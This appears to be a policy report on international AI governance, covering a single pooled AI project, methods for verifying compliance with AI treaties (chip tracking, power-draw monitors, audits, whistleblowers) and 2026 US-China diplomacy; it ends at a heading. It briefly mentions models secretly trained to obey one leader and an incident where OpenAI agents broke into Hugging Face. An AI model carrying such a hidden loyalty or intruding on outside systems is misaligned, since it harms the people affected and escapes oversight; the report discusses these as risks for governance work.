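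A pooled project would also require today's AI companies to give up their independence or work as contractors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that company shares make up much of AI executives' pay and that the American stock market depends heavily on AI. The project would therefore have to buy out investors or let them keep much of the profit. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates existing companies' likely openness as low for an Intelsat or a CERN for AI and medium to high for open investment.

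### Too much power in one place

Merging AI projects removes competitors who could expose or resist abuses. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good. When several companies compete, each has a reason to sell its best models before rivals do, so many people gain access to them. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself. It would also work closely with one government, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly trained its models to obey a particular leader. Such models could help a small group carry out a coup and stay in power permanently.

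The same analysis gives reasons to doubt that a single project would be safer. Governments could restrain a race among Western companies through regulation, and competition sometimes improves safety. A merged project might prompt China to merge its own companies, try harder to steal the model, or even blockade Taiwan. One project would have fewer systems to secure, but its model would be a much more valuable target. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause when the danger was greatest.

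These arguments are strongest against a national project. A global project that included China would have no large outside rival. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also gives a reason to prefer control by several governments even to control by a private company. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, whoever built AGI first might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice, and company boards have never had to restrain power on that scale. If several democracies shared control, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian. They could also agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a few years, as the members of Intelsat did.

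Excluding authoritarian governments makes the project less likely to become authoritarian, but it also excludes China, the rival whose absence does most to keep the race going. Including China would do more to reduce racing, but the United States would probably not accept it as an equal partner, and democratic members would have to share control with a one-party state.

Supporters also point to safeguards such as shutdown switches and split weights. A project could also let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, so it wouldn't control everyone's access. But a project without competitors could drop these rules without losing customers. The switches would have to work against people who controlled the buildings and might have an AI better at hacking than any the other members had. Members could test the switches every few months while the models were still weak, and halt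 training if a test failed, but nobody has shown that such switches would withstand a determined government.

Allowing two or three projects would be a compromise. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single dominant project, suggests that having several would remove much of the worry about concentrated power. In the race model, though, adding a second project brings back most of the danger, because two competitors are only slightly safer than five. If each owned a large part of the other and their governments were allies, they would be less hostile, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

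## How could compliance be checked?

A government is unlikely to restrain its own AI companies for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the AI work a country declares follows the rules, and that the country is not doing other AI work in secret. Secret work is harder to detect because nobody can search every building in a country.

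What inspectors need to establish depends on the limit:

| Limit | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|
| Cap on chips | Where existing chips are and where new ones go |
| Cap on training | What the chips are computing |
| Waiting period before using a new model | When the company began using the model internally |
| Ban on some research | What researchers, and AI models, are working on |
| Tests before release | That the model on sale is the one that passed |

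Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance: security features inside AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. The technical ones could leave less doubt, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of them.

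### The transparency dilemma

Inspections that reassure a rival may also help it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to be likely enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

Their model shows how much inspection an agreement needs. Suppose an agreement leaves a country 10 better off than having none. A secret weapons program would cost it 1 a year, have a 10% chance of success each year, and leave it 40 better off if it succeeded. A year of cheating then brings an average gain of 3 (10% of 40, minus the cost of 1). The country would lose the agreement's benefits if the program succeeded or if inspectors detected it. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a 22% chance each year of detecting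 a program that has not yet succeeded. But if inspections that thorough also revealed how to destroy the country's defenses, the other side might do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had no weapons program to hide. It feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq's programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were, while France would not accept limits without inspections of Germany. Governments did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

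Like those warships, large data centers are visible to outsiders. The work inside them is not, and it may include both a company's most valuable methods and military secrets. Still, rivals sometimes accept close inspection. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make governments uncertain enough about a rival to take that risk, even if they used to expect deception.

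### Finding and counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors there could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data center.

Existing chips are harder to account for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which relies on public sources, covers only 15% of the chips.

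Satellites can find large data centers without the other country's cooperation. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but it missed all four smaller ones. This is only one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

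Satellites alone could not enforce a cap as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, because a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in a little over a day. Inspectors would also need declarations, sales records and building permits to find smaller sites.

Chips can also help prove where they are. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away, and several servers can narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

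Nvidia has a tool that verifies the identity and location of more than 100,000 chips. It requires specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to install the tool, and it plans physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached forbidden users (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

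Counting chips reveals little about how a country's AI works, though it shows how much computing power the country has and where. Trust in the tracking system is a bigger problem. China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its chips give the United States hidden access, and Nvidia says they do not (The Decoder). The American system exists to enforce export controls against China, so a treaty would need a system that both governments could examine.

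### Inspecting data centers

Once inspectors know where a data center is, they can use fairly simple methods to check that its chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that both sides watch the gates where equipment enters and leaves. They rate this as highly feasible within two years and cite the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. Cameras inside could show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips.

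Ansari considers physical inspection ready for use now, but it takes a lot of staff, and periodic visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari thinks equipment that inspectors leave behind does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as it shows when someone has tampered with it. The IAEA applies the same standard to nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI.

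Inspectors on site may learn how a data center is built and protected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections expose less.

A complete shutdown is the easiest to confirm, because inspectors only have to check that the chips have no power. But most proposals would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. Nuclear inspectors monitoring a stock of uranium don't have to do this.

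### Checking what the chips are doing

One approach is to measure a chip's electricity use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its electricity use during permitted work (running a model or standing idle). A program learned the patterns in these recordings and flagged anything different, without needing examples of forbidden training.

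The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, including when Kimpson had disguised the training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier classifiers by other researchers, which learned from examples of training, were up to 98% accurate but sometimes did much worse on disguises that were not in those examples.

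The method exposes little secret information, since the sensor does not read any code or data. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapted to it. At the same false alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips. The results also depend on complete and honest recordings of permitted work. If the recordings are faulty, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

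Electricity use may show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the training follows a treaty's rules. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check this without handing over secrets:

1. As a data center works, trusted hardware records a digital fingerprint of the code, data and results. The fingerprint does not reveal their contents, but any later change to them would produce a different one.
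2. The company later sends encrypted copies of the originals to a neutral data center, which both governments have built and jointly guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the copies match the fingerprints and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. The governments receive only the result.

Inspectors could check a company's account of a training run by rerunning a random sample of the steps. If the company had falsely reported 1% of the steps, and a rerun always exposed a false report, rerunning 300 steps would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one. They would also have to check that the declared work accounted for all the computing the site could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors for this.

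Fingerprints could also help enforce rules on release by showing that the model on sale is the one that passed its tests, though they could not show whether the tests measured the right dangers.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify a treaty's rules on data center computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. They prefer devices outside the chips, which engineers might design, build and install within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The device could help stop people from removing the results of secret work from the data center, but it would not directly reveal the work.

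Meters built into chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Ansari also rated 20 hardware methods, and the ones most needed for a treaty were the least developed.

### Monitoring research

Research is the hardest activity to verify, because much of it takes little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them had been developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers also need to test them on larger clusters, which are easier to find.

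Scher examined 28 ways of verifying or supporting a research ban. These would apply to organizations that had declared themselves, such as today's AI companies, and to chips already under monitoring:

| Method | Scher's judgment |
|---|---|
| AI reviews all code and experiment records | Among the best methods, if inspectors can confirm that every review happened and was competent |
| Full-time auditors on site | American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
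| Monitoring software on work computers | Common in companies, but oversight by foreign inspectors would be new |
| Monitoring chip design software and chip factories | Useful if the treaty also restricts research on better chips |
| Signed statements from several employees | Cheap and easy to start, but ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Registering research plans in advance | Mainly prevents accidental violations |
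| Review before publication | Has precedents in nuclear secrecy, but would end some open sharing of code |
| Teaching researchers the rules | Cheap and helpful to whistleblowers, but not a check in itself |
| Records available on request | Easier to accept than auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Testing models for unexplained improvement | Can justify an investigation, but cannot prove a violation |
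| Secure workplaces | A supplement if monitoring software is not enough |
| Reviewing training runs for new methods | Especially valuable, because it keeps forbidden discoveries off the large monitored clusters |
| Scanning what people ask AI models to do | Companies already scan for other misuse, but proving full coverage to outsiders is hard |
| Checking training data for forbidden improvements | Needs more research |
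| Classifying experiments by chip activity | Difficult unless the rule is simple, such as a ban on all training |
| Chips that run only approved models | Faces serious technical problems, and similar controls on digital media have a poor record |

On-site auditors would resemble the embedded evaluators now at Anthropic, but they would answer to a treaty body and the company could not send them away.

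These methods are more intrusive than counting chips because they cover unpublished ideas and individuals' daily work. Scher warns that governments could misuse them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Automated reviews would expose less by showing human inspectors only suspicious cases, but both countries would have to trust the AI doing the reviewing.

Scher expects AI models to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. Models are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. But monitoring software closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

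### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher puts most weight on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding secret projects, and governments could use both now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

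Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of a whistleblower exposing a project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 100 people know and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With ten people, it is 26%. Whistleblowing would therefore become less reliable as AI replaced human researchers.

Whistleblowers can report without revealing many secrets if their reports are confidential and cover only treaty violations. Interviews with researchers are almost as easy to start, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff. Officials from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent abuse. Scher also proposes that world leaders tell their citizens to report violations, even those ordered by a superior. In 1973 the head of the CIA similarly ordered his employees to report activities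 outside the agency's legal powers.

Scher is more doubtful about lie detector tests. The CIA and the National Security Agency require staff to take them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable, so a result could at most prompt further investigation. Undercover operations might catch people offering to work for a secret project or rent chips to it. International search warrants could provide stronger evidence, though the surprise inspections allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention have never been used.

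Intelligence agencies can study satellite images, intercept communications, follow payments and recruit informants without the other country's consent. From the 1970s onward, nuclear arms treaties barred members from interfering with some of this monitoring. But AI research may be harder to detect than a weapons program, because chips and data centers are its only large physical traces. Evidence from spying is also hard to share. Coe and Vaynman note that a government that published it might convince other countries but lose its source. If the government kept the evidence secret instead, other countries could be unable to check its accusation.

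### As training gets cheaper

All checks on compute get harder as developers learn to do more with less. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, then after five years of work on verification, inspectors would have to detect almost 8,000 times less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would remain effective for longer because inspectors follow each chip, although the cost would rise as more sites came under the rules.

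Supporters of limits want to start tracking chips early. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement, and those would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme assuming that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so it would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

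Scher and colleagues would slow the improvement itself by restricting research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. At 10%, if progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed would fall only about 2.4-fold over five years. That would make verification much easier, but the estimate is speculative, and a few AI models working in secret might replace many of the researchers who had stopped.

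Once people have downloaded a model's weights, inspectors cannot account for every copy. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so if a downloaded model could do AI research by itself, a secret project would need few experts and little equipment.

Scher mainly proposes preventing companies from building or releasing such models. For example, a treaty could require that computer code make up no more than 5% of a new model's training data and that the model score poorly on tests of AI research. Companies could also guard their weights and methods more closely, though Scher doubts that their security would withstand a determined government. These measures would not affect models already in circulation. But inspectors could still review training on the large monitored clusters, to prevent a secret project from using those clusters to turn its discoveries into a frontier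 model.

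## What do governments want, and what have they signed?

Governments reached several international understandings about AI in 2026, but none stops a company from building an AI system or lets foreign inspectors into a data center. The United States wants to keep its lead, China wants to catch up and help write the rules, and most other governments want a say in a technology they largely buy from abroad.

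### The United States

President Trump told reporters on November 20, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's abbreviation for AI, or "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, blames AI-based cyberattacks on Chinese models and says the best defense is for American labs to remain at the frontier. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so an American lead does not protect against accidents in American labs.

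Trump rejected a slowdown in September, though he has since become more open to rules. Just before he met Chinese leader Xi Jinping that month, he posted that AI would be a major topic of their talks, though he preferred to "leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). After their next meeting, in November, he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would probably rule out a strict compute cap, because investors value AI companies largely for models the companies have yet to build. It leaves room for tests and audits like those in the White House Accord.

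### China

Chinese leaders say that AI must stay under human control. Xi repeated this to Trump in November, according to the state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff, 2026). The position hardly restricts China, since a government can insist on human control and still develop AI as fast as it likes. It also suits the Communist Party, which, according to an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks (2026), worries that AI could threaten its own rule as well as international stability.

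China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The Chinese government was hostile to Amodei's plan for a slowdown, which would have kept American controls on chip exports in place while asking China to hold back. A freeze would also preserve the large American lead in computing. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%.

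China also objects to technology clubs that exclude it. Its foreign ministry said in November that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not form closed groups along ideological lines. China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a July meeting of policy specialists that Tanner and colleagues summarize, speakers said the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. It had no Western members and few African ones. The speakers thought China had helped other countries more by letting them download its models. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risks seriously before someone built human-level AI.

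### Other governments

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, want an international institution for AI. Støre compares it to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, supports their initiative because the risks cross borders, and a small country cannot protect itself from a model trained abroad.

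Many governments care at least as much about obtaining AI as about restraining it. In more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN conference on AI in July, governments were the only group to put building up countries' own abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. India has long argued that rules must not lock in the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Canada signed two declarations on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 and also promised to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company. An inspectorate that only restricted AI would have much less support than one that also gave these governments access to it.

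### What they have accepted

| Agreement or forum | United States | China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Yes | Channel not operating as of November 16 |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Yes | Yes | Announced on November 20, without published rules |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | No | Open to more signatories |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | No | No | Open to more signatories |
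| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Next session in May 2027 |
| Pax Silica | Leads it | No | Operating, with a pilot project planned |

The only joint efforts that include both leading powers are talks and an understanding about military decisions. Neither has signed the two declarations that call for outside checks on AI companies.

### The incident channel

Trump and Xi first agreed to formal government talks on AI in May, during Trump's visit to China (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then spent about eight hours preparing for the September summit in Washington. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. It said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although Chinese statements still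 refer to AI.

The September agreement commits the two governments to little more than talking. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune contrasts this with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

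The attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the US government could not have warned China in time, because nobody in the United States yet knew that an American company was responsible. A useful channel would also need rules that make companies detect such incidents and report them quickly to their own governments.

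Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help with a later treaty, because each government would have to understand the other's tests before relying on them. But the American broadcaster VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating six days later. Senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

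### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, China. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

Bessent's two statements differ in scope. A drone that picked its own targets in a small raid would violate the first but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

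The nearest precedent is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more kinds of decision, so it is more ambitious but harder to interpret. It does not apply to companies' training runs, research or products. It also has not stopped the US military from expanding its use of AI. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

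### The call for control

On September 21, Stubb and Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign.

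The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

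The third request is weaker than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The institution would "enable" verification but might not send its own inspectors. It would call a meeting when a model became too capable, but it would have no stated power to stop the work. The signatories ask UN members only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The tests the signatories request, like other rules on release, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

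In the Finnish press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Støre says that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. The declaration contains no such demand, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not openly call for a slowdown. Leaving that out probably made it easier for governments with their own AI ambitions to sign.

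Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a world agreement would take years. He argues that society is losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that the European Union and the United States could already enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison (quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). This could deter careless testing soon, but it would not bind Chinese companies working in China.

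### The Paris Call

France followed on November 9 with a declaration that companies could sign too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies as signatories. Of the five American developers that use the most compute, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and no Chinese company signed. Bessent joined the discussion by video, but the United States did not sign.

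Signatories of the Paris Call promise to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Companies would follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, and submit to independent evaluation. The signatories also agreed to give early warnings and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

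These promises are more concrete than those in the September declaration, and they come from companies that could carry them out. But the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but Canada's official version omits the word. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

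### The UN dialogue and panel

The UN is the only forum where every government has a seat. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva in July, with all 193 members invited. The Dialogue places no obligations on members beyond discussion. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mostly about adopting AI and economic growth. The General Assembly has authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

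A separate scientific panel of 40 experts, appointed for three years, warned in its first report that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on. The panel's leaders refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would make the evidence look political. In September, the panel published a brief on AI safety and loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

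The panel could help experts reach the kind of consensus that the ozone treaty relied on. But it has no power to inspect laboratories, and its findings depend on what companies choose to reveal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked frontier companies to work with the panel. He also supports the idea of a new international institution and ranks runaway AI alongside climate change and inequality as an existential threat, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

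### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, aims to protect its members' access to chips, minerals and energy. Its members have not agreed to any limits on AI. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favor of AI growth.

On November 15, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that ten members had signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Besides the United States, they were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. The State Department has said that Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any country. China has reason to doubt this, since the declaration mentions "non-market policies", the kind of term American officials often use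 to describe Chinese practices.

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the call for control, so a government can join an American supply network and still ask for international oversight. Some members of Pax Silica also want reassurance about their access to American models. The US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 earlier in the year.

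One part of Pax Silica could eventually help treaty inspectors. The State Department plans to record where chips and minerals come from so that they can clear customs faster, starting with a pilot in Panama. A treaty that tracked AI chips would need similar records, open to China as well.

### Do limits follow from talking?

War on the Rocks interprets the US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary exchanges that help rivals avoid misunderstandings without limiting what either may build. Both governments can want this while racing, because neither would want to start a war over an AI error. According to the article, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly caused a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

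The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other's moves. Less than two months after the hotline agreement, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the missile crisis had frightened both governments, so the hotline probably did not lead to the ban.

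The first limits on long-range missiles came nine years after the hotline, at the Moscow summit of May 1972. The two navies also agreed there on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Here too, better relations probably explain both agreements. The hotline did not stop the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

Europe offers better evidence that exchanges can grow into limits. In 1975, 35 countries agreed in Helsinki to announce large military exercises in advance. In 1986 they added inspections that the host could not refuse, and in 1990 members of the two rival alliances accepted limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft. By then officers on both sides had practice visiting each other's forces. But the process took 15 years, and the biggest advances came only after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

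Channels can also help governments carry out treaties. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open centers for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and later used them to send the notifications that arms treaties required. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' role to cyber incidents. An AI channel between the United States and China could similarly carry notices of large training runs if the two countries ever agreed to give them.

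Such measures are easy to abandon because they are voluntary. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces as part of a European exchange. The same year, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defense chiefs. Channels like this are least reliable when relations are worst and the two governments most need to talk.

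This history gives some reason to build the channel but little reason to expect limits soon. Where limits did follow, leaders had separately decided they wanted them. Trump and Xi have both said they want safer AI, but neither has offered to build less of it.

Their next chance is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Publishing the text of the "joint guardrails" or defining an AI incident would be real progress. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and plans to make AI a priority, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

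The new US Congress, which convenes in January 2027, will matter more if talks turn to binding limits, because Trump can make a political declaration on his own but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could also act without a treaty. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility for military AI and on soldiers' skills in using it. Neither has passed, and he would have to reintroduce them in January.

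## Would an agreement between the United States and China hold?

The United States could restrain its own companies without waiting for China. Amodei wants democracies to start slowing down before any global deal, but he accepts that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than their lead. How much the United States can slow down alone without falling behind therefore depends on how large its lead is and where it comes from.

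### How far behind is China?

An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

The lower figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found an average lag of about seven months. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often wait months to release their best models, so the true lag may be about two months longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind. It reports that the gap could now grow to nine months.

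The higher figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. There is little evidence for the distillation estimate, but subtracting it leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch AI observed.

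Distillation is one form of what ChinaTalk calls "drafting", a term taken from cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese companies can also copy methods that American companies have already tested, buy training data a few months later for much less, hear about new techniques, or steal secrets.

Release delays and compute limits would affect the lead in different ways. Suppose American companies built models as fast as before but held each one back for six extra months of safety tests. Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. But a release delay does not slow capability growth inside the companies.

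Limits on compute, or on using AI for AI research, would slow American companies and reduce their lead. They would be unlikely to lose all of it, according to ChinaTalk's analysis, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. If a 16-fold compute advantage (four doublings) gives a 13-month lead, halving American compute would shorten the lead by roughly three months. Cutting American compute to a quarter would eliminate roughly all of the present lead, although Chinese companies would then have less to copy.

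American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But when a customer uses a model to write software, the model's actions remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden. Chinese companies can check whether the code works and train on it. Coding speeds up AI research more than any other skill.

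Even with a large lead, the United States may not feel far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country should be before it slowed down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks misleading evidence sustains their anxiety about China, as when people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. In *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) also argues that people who expect a slowdown to hand China victory misread China's capabilities. If they are right, better measurements of China's lag will not be enough to make American politicians willing to slow down.

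### If the leader stops

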